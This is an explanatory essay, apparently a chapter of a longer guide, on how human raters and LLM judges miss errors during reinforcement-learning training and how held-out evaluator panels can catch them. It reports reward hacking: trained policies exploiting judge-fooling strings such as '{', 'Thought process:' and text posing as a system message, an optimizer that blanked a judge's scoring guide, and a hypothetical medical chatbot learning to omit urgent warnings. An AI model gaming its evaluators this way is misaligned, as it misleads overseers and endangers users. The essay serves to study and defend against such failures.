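OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind on the contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function that should have created separate lists created several references to the same list, so changing one would change them all. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably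 subtler.

Contractors from the same pool then reviewed code in which others had planted bugs. They had a median of five years' Python experience, took about 50 minutes per task, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews that raised few points, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of some bugs. These contractors were asked to find faults, so raters who only have to give a score might miss even more.

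The team also looked for errors that raters had already missed by running an AI reviewer over answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the AI reviewer reported a problem, contractors who saw its report agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without such reports, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the AI reviewer had flagged, and some of its reports described bugs that didn't exist. But one would expect such figures if raters from the same pool share blind spots.

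Planted errors differ from the ones a model makes by itself. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than bugs contractors had caught during ordinary rating work. But errors that raters have already caught are a poor test of what raters miss. An external check of correctness, such as a test suite, avoids both problems. The researchers took competition programming problems that came with test suites and sampled ChatGPT many times to get some solutions that passed and some that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from each pair, without running the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and with enough sampling the researchers could find pairs that the contractors struggled to tell apart. A medical team without a test suite can have its physicians check real answers from the starting model and add the wrong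 ones to the audit.

Experts miss planted errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an LLM judge's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A team therefore can't work out a panel's false positive rate from its members'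 qualifications.

How an answer presents its advice also matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model's advice. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it came with one. The two kinds of answer may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a good reason to plant the same error both in a plain answer and in one with references, since a policy could easily learn to add references.

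Omissions need their own category. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Clinicians who check AI-drafted medical notes may have the same difficulty, according to *For the record*, a review of the software that writes them. A note with something missing may contain nothing that looks wrong. In a chatbot's answer, the missing part could be a warning to go to hospital immediately.

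The study by Shekar and colleagues comes close to an audit of a lay medical panel. Participants called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones. Some low-accuracy answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong, so 87% is a rough estimate of the false positive rate.

### Auditing an LLM judge

An LLM judge is much cheaper to audit and can grade thousands of planted errors, but the audit has to use the same prompt as training. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed manuscripts containing 145 known errors. They caught 12.1% with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with one that emphasised verification. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any error that reversed the direction of a trend.

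Judges also vary widely in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system caught 82% of one broad type of planted error in astrophysics papers. Two open models specialised in reviewing machine learning papers caught less than 3% of all planted errors, even in their own field. Judges can also be swayed by style. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports from months of using LLM judges in commercial systems that, when grading code, they gave too much credit for clean structure and descriptive comments and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the program ran. Badly written test answers could therefore make a judge look stricter than it is.

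### From blind spots to exposure

False positive rates show where the evaluators are weak, but they don't show which weakness training will exploit, because that also depends on how often the policy makes each error. Exposure combines the two quantities. It is the share of the policy's answers that contain an error, multiplied by the share of those answers that the evaluators accept. With invented numbers for two blind spots of the medical panel:

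| Blind spot | Share of answers with the error | False positive rate | Accepted errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the wrong treatment | 0.4% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Leaves out an urgent warning | 5% | 70% | 35 |

Training is likely to reinforce leaving out the warning first, because approved answers with that error are about ten times as common as approved answers with a wrong treatment. A team that looked only at the false positive rates would deal with wrong treatments first.

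Physicians have to label a sample of the starting model's answers to fill in the first column. Measuring rare errors takes a large sample. If the physicians find four wrong treatments in 1,000 answers, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1%. If the company uses a reward model, it should also score the planted answers with that model.

### A test of exposure

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether exposure, computed before training, predicts which loophole a policy exploits first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate rule-based checker recorded whether the answers were correct.

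The researchers used seven judges with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters. They measured the accuracy of six of them on the policy's genuine attempts and found it to be 93 to 99%, with equal weight on right and wrong answers. They also tested all seven on 14 patterns that contained no mathematics, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", a bare claim that the answer is correct, and text written to look like a system message. Each judge saw every pattern as the answer to 471 problems, and most of the judges accepted some of them. One judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while another accepted no pattern on more than 0.4%. The largest judge accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost none of the other patterns.

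The starting model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for it to learn them in training runs of this length. So the researchers planted them in the policy too. They made three starting policies by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They rotated the shares among the patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern while keeping the judge's false positive rate for it the same.

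Each training step used 256 answers, so the researchers expressed exposure as the expected number of rewarded answers per step:

exposure = 256 × (share of answers with the pattern) × (false positive rate)

Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four of the judges with the three starting policies and a hard and an easy set of problems. Another nine used the other three judges on hard problems, and the last three were controls without planted patterns. Every ten steps, the researchers measured the share of the policy's answers that used a pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two measurements in a row.

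The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the false positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced the pattern. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of these runs and was the policy's most common pattern in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

The false positive rate was still informative. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 97% of the time, and a higher false positive rate about 94% of the time. A judge's accuracy on genuine attempts was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Of two closely related judges, one was 98% accurate and the other 93%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and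 the less accurate one in only one.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the policy began exploiting it. By then, the pattern had typically been rewarded several hundred times. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

### Predictions and later takeovers

The researchers made predictions for ten more runs before training. Six of the runs started from new policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In each pair, one pattern had higher exposure, and the other had either a higher false positive rate or a higher frequency.

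In one pair, the policy produced "{" in 2.46% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. The figures for "Thought process:" were 0.66% and 86%. These gave exposures of about 4.3 and 1.5, so the researchers predicted that the policy would exploit "{" first. They expected this at around step 62, with a 90% window from step 33 to step 117, and it happened at step 40. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first, and exploitation began within the predicted window but earlier than the central estimate.

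In the other four runs, the researchers repeated earlier ones but rejected one pattern by rule, as a team might do after discovering a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, while the false positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure was wrong, the pattern it picked had a false positive rate of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the pattern had little advantage. In two of the four runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, because the policy moved on to another pattern. Fixing only the most exposed blind spot may therefore gain a team very little time.

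Exposure at the start doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the policy began exploiting "Thought process:" ten steps after it began exploiting "{", and by the end "Thought process:" had replaced "{". In six runs in total, the policy later exploited another pattern, and each time the later pattern had a higher false positive rate than the first.

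This happens because training reinforces answers that do better than the other answers to the same problem. At first the judge accepted about 22% of all answers, so both patterns did better than average. Once most of the answers were "{", which the judge accepted about 69% of the time, a pattern could become more common only if the judge accepted it more often than that and the policy still produced it. In another run, the pattern with the higher false positive rate had already disappeared from the policy's answers, so the first one remained. In the medical example, wrong treatments could become the bigger problem later in training, because the panel accepts them more often than it accepts missing warnings. The company should therefore measure how often the policy makes each error throughout training.

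### Why hard problems are more dangerous

The policy exploited patterns only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which the starting model had solved five to seven times in eight, the policy exploited no patterns, even at exposures of up to 9.4. The researchers attribute this difference to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

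GRPO has the policy answer each problem several times, in this study eight. An answer earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of

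√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Suppose that on a hard problem the policy makes seven genuine attempts, all wrong, and also tries "{", which the judge accepts. Then q is 1/8. On an easy problem, the judge might accept "{" and five of the seven genuine attempts, so q is 3/4.

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Average reward | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.354 | 0.463 |
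| **Advantage of an accepted answer** | **2.47** | **0.54** |
| Advantage of a rejected answer | −0.35 | −1.62 |

The accepted "{" gets over four times as much reinforcement on the hard problem. If the judge had rejected it, the penalty would have been much larger on the easy problem. No judge accepts an exploit every time, so an exploit is reinforced on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61 to 67% on easy ones. A pattern with a false positive rate of 63% is therefore accepted far more often than the average answer on hard problems, but about as often on easy ones.

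At those acceptance rates, a successful exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easier ones. The researchers calculated that removing the division by the standard deviation, as one variant of GRPO does, would still leave a gap of roughly two to one. But they didn't train policies with that variant, and the two sets of problems differed in source as well as difficulty, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. A score that also accounted for how often the judge accepted ordinary answers separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure alone did.

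Human raters may also be worse at spotting errors on hard tasks, as the contractors in OpenAI's programming experiment were. The medical company should therefore audit difficult questions separately. Suppose it trains with GRPO, and the panel accepts 75% of all answers to routine questions but 70% of those that omit the urgent warning. Answers with the omission then score slightly below average, so training discourages it. If the panel accepts only 30% of all answers to difficult questions but still accepts 70% of those that omit the warning, they score well above average, and training strongly encourages the omission.

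### Errors that nobody lists

The study's conditions were very different from those of a medical chatbot. It used one small policy, only on mathematics. The patterns were short strings that a program could recognise, and the policy produced them often enough to matter only because the researchers had trained it to. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained these strings. The 12 runs with exploitation came from only three starting policies, and the three control runs, without planted patterns, showed no exploitation. The principle that an error has to occur before an evaluator can reward it should hold more widely, but the threshold of 1.92 and the timing formula probably won't.

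An audit also can't measure errors that nobody has thought of, and larger policies may find exploits that aren't on any list. Wahi describes an exploit that a list of grading mistakes would probably have missed. An optimizer was rewriting an LLM judge's instructions to bring its scores for code closer to those of human reviewers. It replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores. The surrounding software then recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. This was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier scores of 4 and 5, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the new instructions.

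Wahi suggests adding test cases that no system could pass legitimately, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. These cases can reveal an exploit that nobody predicted, but only if the exploit also works on them.

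## Choosing evaluators to keep out of training

Evaluators who took no part in training can catch errors that an audit with planted answers doesn't cover, but only if they don't accept the same wrong answers as the training panel. The medical company therefore has to pick these evaluators before training starts and keep their judgments from the engineers who choose between versions of the chatbot.

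### Splitting by evaluator

Developers normally train a model on most of the questions and hold out the rest for testing. If the same people produced both sets, both contain those people's habits. A model that has learned the habits scores well on the test, which looks like skill at the task.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed how large this effect can be. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. When they held out everything written by five of the workers, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size, for all five groups of workers they tried. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in roughly half the cases.

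To check whether the held-out workers had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved 10 to 30% of one prolific worker's questions into the training set. On OpenBookQA and a second dataset, CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. A few examples would hardly have helped so much if the questions were just harder, so the model had probably been relying on habits that differ from worker to worker. The change was marginal on the third dataset, which had about 400,000 examples from 380 workers.

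Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, found the same thing in questions about television clips. Without seeing the clips, their model picked the right answer out of five 51% of the time when the same ten workers had written the training and test questions. The researchers then left each worker's questions out of training in turn and tested the model on them. Accuracy fell in nine of the ten cases, by 2 to 21 points, and rose in the tenth, where the worker's questions seemed to resemble everyone else's. They recommend using different annotators for training, validation (where developers compare versions) and the final test.

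The workers in both studies wrote questions and did not grade answers, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about ratings. But the reason for splitting by person is the same. A reward model that has learned a rater's habits will also predict that rater's verdicts on new questions.

### OpenAI's test with new labelers

Ouyang and colleagues ran such a test on raters when they built InstructGPT. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested the models on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of the labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of the held-out group's. Two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for either score to be higher.

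The small gap shows that the reward models had learned little that was peculiar to individual labelers, but not that the labelers were right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI had selected the labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. All five groups also worked from the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. If all five groups made the same mistake, a reward model that had learned it from four of them would also predict it in the fifth.

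The five-group test also does not evaluate the policy. Most of the comparisons were between answers from models that had gone through only the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning later makes other kinds of answers common, and a reward model that is accurate on the old answers may be inaccurate on the new ones.

OpenAI did test its finished models with a separate set of labelers who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. This is better evidence because it concerns the trained policy's outputs. The new labelers had not taken the screening test, but they came from the same vendors as the training labelers. GPT-3 was also a much weaker model, so their preference for InstructGPT doesn't show which errors both groups accept.

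Newer work suggests that reward models can generalize poorly to new datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on human preferences, used it to label more data, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then tested both models on datasets from other sources. In one case, the larger model beat its small teacher by 0.3 points on the original dataset and by 4.7 points on a second, but did 2.6 points worse than the teacher on a third. The datasets differed in their prompts and answer styles as well as their annotators, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect was due to the annotators. A clean test would have new evaluators judge the same answers as the old ones.

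### Who would catch what the panel misses

The planted answers from the audit can help the company choose its held-out evaluators. Suppose the training panel accepted 60 of 100 planted errors, and two other groups each accepted 40. Although their totals match, the first group accepted 38 of the 60 errors that the panel missed, and the second accepted only 20. The first group could therefore reveal 22 of the panel's misses and the second 40. A group that catches more of the planted misses will probably catch more of the unplanted ones too, though nobody can be sure in advance.

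Evaluators who know the subject are the obvious choice, and their verdicts often differ from those of lay evaluators. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all with graduate training in creative writing, and language models imitated well-known authors. The writers and 131 lay judges then compared the results in pairs without knowing which texts were human. When the models worked from a prompt with sample passages, the writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs, while the lay judges preferred the AI text. The lay judges mostly explained their choices by flow and clarity, while the writers talked about narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

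The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The writers now preferred the AI text in 62% of pairs, which brought them into agreement with the lay judges. The judges were the same people, and only the model had changed. If a company measures how much two panels disagree about an early version of its chatbot, that measurement could therefore be badly wrong for a later version.

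Expertise also doesn't fully determine how someone judges writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which average readers ranked AI writing above human writing and literary experts ranked it below. The paper also groups readers by what they valued. One group, made up mostly but not entirely of lay readers, cared most about readability and richness of language.

Experts and other raters can disagree because of inattention as well as differences in knowledge. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowdworkers' ratings of summaries with experts' ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The crowd's median rating had an agreement with the experts of 0.02 on coherence, 0.06 on relevance and −0.35 on consistency. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, whereas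 the experts' most common score varied. People who give a 4 to everything may be paying little attention, and attentive lay raters might have agreed with the experts more often.

Averaging over several lay raters helps up to a point. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had lay people and experts score emotional-support replies from language models. On how soothing a reply was, the two experts agreed with each other at 0.80, and the average lay score agreed with the average expert score at 0.53. Pairs of lay raters agreed at only 0.27, measured on a similar scale. On another quality, Endorse, the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40, and the average lay rating agreed with theirs about as well, so an expert panel would have been an unreliable standard for that quality.

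Experts sometimes share the public's preferences. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated answers from language models above answers written by licensed therapists. The models' answers may have been better, but the paper also notes that fluent style can affect people's ratings more than accuracy does, and therapists may be as susceptible to this as anyone else. The company should test the physicians with its planted errors too before relying on them.

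### Time, information and background

There is less evidence about time, and it mostly concerns people who write test questions. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 crowdworkers and recorded their keystrokes and working time. They looked for signs of shortcuts, such as spending little time, copying from the passage, or always putting the right answer first. Models trained on questions from the workers who took the most shortcuts generalised worst. It seems likely that hurried raters also give poorer verdicts, but they didn't test that. The company could test this cheaply by giving a random half of its held-out raters twice as long.

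Extra information can help an evaluator more than extra skill, as a second camera would have with the robot hand, but some information introduces bias. Shekar and colleagues had physicians rate medical answers from a language model and from doctors. Physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the model's answers significantly lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, rated the two kinds of answer about equally. The two groups were small and contained different people, so the label may not explain the entire difference. It is sensible to show held-out evaluators the patient's record and any logs of what the chatbot did, but hide which version wrote the answer.

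A panel from a different background will disagree with the training panel for many harmless reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of answers. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, over 75% involved matters like length, level of detail or an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of them in one dataset and 24% in the other. So if the company asks its new panel only which answer is better, most of the disagreement with the old panel could be about style. It should ask the new raters to mark factual errors separately from their preference.

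Real panels tend to differ in several ways at once. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, nine of the ten laypeople lived in Europe, compared with two of the five physicians, and the laypeople's average age was about 25. Differences between the two groups' ratings could therefore come from age or country as well as medical training. If the company can afford two held-out panels, one could consist of lay raters like those in training but with more time, and the other of physicians under the ordinary time limit. Comparing each with the training panel would help show whether a gap in ratings comes from time or medical training.

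### LLM judges that make the same mistakes

When a team trains against one LLM judge, a second judge from a different company is less independent of the first than it seems, though it is easy to hold out and is the obvious choice.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection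 between them.

A judge model that would itself give a wrong answer to a question will mark that answer correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often by more when the judge and the model came from the same provider. Both the training judge and a held-out judge can therefore mark a policy's wrong answers correct, even if the policy has not adapted to the held-out judge.

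Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The basic form of the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

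If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

They then had nine judges grade the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. They conclude that holding out a judge is not enough if the judge resembles the model it grades. They also found that models' mistakes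 become more alike as the models become more capable, so the problem may get worse.

Judges can favor their own model family even when none of them grades its own work. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge answers from other models in the same four families. A judge gave its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other three judges gave that same family. Comparing judges on the same family's answers is necessary because answer quality can look like bias. The Qwen judge seems heavily biased if one only looks at how often it preferred Qwen answers to the rest, but much of that preference arose because the Qwen answers were the best in the set. The verdict also changed in 55% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, so a team should run every comparison in both orders.

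Adding judges helps much less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

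With k = 9 judges, the panel is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The panel did worse than its best member on two of the three datasets and was not measurably better on the third. The figure for human annotators on the first dataset was 5.8 effective votes, but this comparison favours humans because the correct answers were the majority verdict of 100 human annotators.

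Results from two other fields are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. Their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although this panel did outperform each of its members.

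*SynthAVE* also found that errors were less correlated between judges from different families (0.34) than between judges from the same family (0.53). By the formula above, five judges from one family would be equivalent to 1.6 independent votes and five from different families to 2.1, which is a small gain. Since models from different families still share many errors, a held-out panel for an LLM judge should include something other than language models, such as physicians or an automatic check.

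### How many raters

Human raters raise a different problem of correlation. Some people are generous and some are strict, so 50 ratings from one person carry less information than single ratings from 50 people. If each person gives m ratings, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of r, then

effective ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between ratings from the same rater, and it doesn't include errors that different raters share. A pilot study can estimate r as the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between raters. The table uses r = 0.1 and shows the margin of error for an approval rate of 60%.

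| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Effective ratings | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 | ±7.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | ±4.2 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 | ±6.9 points |

Spreading the same 1,000 ratings over 100 people roughly triples the number of effective ratings. Asking the original 20 people for ten times as many ratings adds little, because 20 people can never provide more than 20/0.1 = 200 effective ratings.

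Uneven workloads also reduce the effective number of ratings. Suppose the company hires 100 raters and pays by the answer, and ten of them rate 55 answers each while the other 90 rate five each, for the same total of 1,000. The formula's m must then be the average workload weighted by ratings, which is 32.5, and the effective number drops from 526 to 241. A cap on ratings per person prevents this.

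*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) handled the problem properly by collecting 10,920 judgments from 544 readers and calculating margins of error that allow for correlation within each reader. At the other extreme, *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, based its human evaluation on 30 prompts and one annotator, who was also an author. With r = 0.1, 30 ratings from one person count as about eight independent ratings. By the same calculation, 1,000 ratings from a single LLM judge would count as about ten when estimating what judges in general would say.

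The job is easier because the company mainly wants to know how much approval rose during training. If each rater scores answers from both the starting chatbot and the trained one, without knowing which is which, much of the rater's general strictness cancels out of the difference. This also reduces a problem raised in *PEBS* (2026), which notes that people use a 0–100 scale so differently that their pooled scores describe an average rater who matches none of them.

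### How a held-out panel wears out

A panel is no longer held out once its verdicts help decide which version of a model to keep. This can happen even when no one thinks of the selection as training. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, chose the final version of their imitation-stage model by its score from the reward model, so the labelers' opinions had already shaped the policy before reinforcement learning began.

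Held-out scores are also subject to the winner's curse, which they were meant to guard against, if the company uses them to choose which version of its chatbot to release. Suppose it trains ten equally good versions and releases the one its held-out panel likes best. With 526 effective ratings per version, each approval rate has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten rates is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the winner's approval rate is overestimated by 3.3 points. With 169 effective ratings per version, the overestimate is 5.8 points.

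Picking the best version from a fixed list does limited damage, because the overestimate of its score grows slowly with the length of the list. For 100 versions, it is 2.5 standard errors. The overestimate can be much larger when each new attempt builds on the panel's earlier scores. In a textbook example, somebody tries to predict 500 yes-or-no verdicts by guessing. They submit 100 sets of random guesses and learn only the total score of each set. The best set will match about 56% of the verdicts. But if they reverse every set that scored below half and then take a majority vote of all 100, the combined guesses will match about 64% of these verdicts and still only 50% of any new ones. Engineers who adjust a chatbot after each report from the held-out panel are doing something similar, usually without meaning to.

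A statistical procedure called the reusable holdout can slow this down. It compares a score on the training data with the same score on the held-out data. It reports the held-out score, with some random noise added, only if the two differ by more than a set threshold. The medical company could borrow the idea by telling its engineers only whether the held-out raters' score trails the training panel's by more than, say, five points. The procedure's mathematical guarantee wouldn't apply, because it covers chance differences between two samples from the same population, and the company chose its held-out panel for being different from the training panel.

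Choosing a model version by a held-out panel's ratings can make those ratings overestimate its quality in a way that statistics can't fully correct. Suppose the panel consists of nurses, and nurses tend to trust answers with references. Choosing the version they like best then favours versions that add references, whether or not the references support the advice. Fresh ratings from these nurses, or from others with the same habit, would correct only the part of the overestimate that is due to chance.

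The simplest way to limit the use of a panel of evaluators is the three-way split that Yang and colleagues recommend. One group of evaluators supplies the reward. Engineers can use a second group, the development panel, to choose between versions as often as they like, but nobody treats its scores as independent evidence. A third group judges only the version that the company intends to release, on questions that neither earlier group has seen. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* likewise used its automatic evaluators only at test time.

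If the final panel rejects a version, the company will want to fix it and test it on the panel again, but by then the panel's verdict has influenced the model. The company can prepare for this by dividing the final panel into groups, using each group once, and then moving that group to the development panel. Smaller groups make the results less precise. If a panel of 100 raters who give ten ratings each is split into five groups of 20, each group provides about 105 effective ratings, and the margin of error on an approval rate of 60% grows from 4.2 points to 9.4. The company should therefore set the number of attempts before it hires anyone, and recruit enough raters for each.

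## Comparing scores from training and held-out evaluators during training

The medical company can use its panels to measure the approval gap and the transfer gap while the chatbot trains. It saves a copy of the chatbot, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and has its evaluators score each one. The company can then see when a gap opened and which earlier version to go back to, whereas a single test at the end could show only that a gap exists.

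### Scoring the checkpoints

Before training, the company sets aside several hundred patient questions that the chatbot will never train on. Every checkpoint generates new answers to all of them, because the chatbot's earlier answers may no longer resemble its current ones. The training panel and the held-out panel judge the same answers. Physicians' time is expensive, so they supply the reference judgment on only a subset, which the company should pick at random. If it sent the physicians only the answers that the two lay panels disagreed on, it would never find the errors that both panels accept.

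Raters can become stricter or more lenient over the months of a project. If the company collected ratings for each checkpoint as soon as it was saved, a change in the raters would look like a change in the chatbot. The company can avoid this by shuffling answers from several checkpoints into one queue, without showing raters which checkpoint produced each answer. If it needs results during training, it can add some of the starting model's answers to each batch and measure how much higher the current checkpoint scores than those answers.

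The scores also have to be on the same scale. Yes-or-no acceptance works for people and most LLM judges, but a reward model's raw output has no natural unit. Another option is to have every evaluator compare each new answer with the starting model's answer to the same question and record how often the new one wins, a rate that starts at 50% for every evaluator.

Small gaps between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. Suppose the physicians grade the model's answers to the same 200 questions at two checkpoints, and their verdict changes on a fifth of the questions. The change in accuracy then has a margin of error of about six points, so the company should look for a trend over several checkpoints.

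In this invented example, the numbers are the percentage of answers that each group accepts:

| | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training panel | 60 | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Held-out lay raters | 58 | 66 | 67 | 77 |
| Physicians (reference judgment) | 55 | 63 | 63 | 57 |
| **Approval gap** | 0 | **0** | **10** | **26** |
| **Transfer gap** | 0 | **0** | **9** | **9** |

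By step 200 all three scores have risen by 8 points, so the improvement is real. Over the next 200 steps the training panel's score rises by another 10 points while the other two hardly move. The chatbot has learned something that appeals to this panel in particular, such as the cautious wording that the panel's instructions favoured. Between steps 400 and 600, both lay panels' scores rise by 10 points while accuracy falls by 6, so the chatbot is now exploiting a mistake that the two panels share.

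The transfer gap stays at 9 during that last stretch because the two lay panels' approval scores changed by the same amount. A team without physicians would see both panels' approval peak at step 600 and would probably release that version of the chatbot, which is less accurate than the one from step 200.

### Two preference models and a curve

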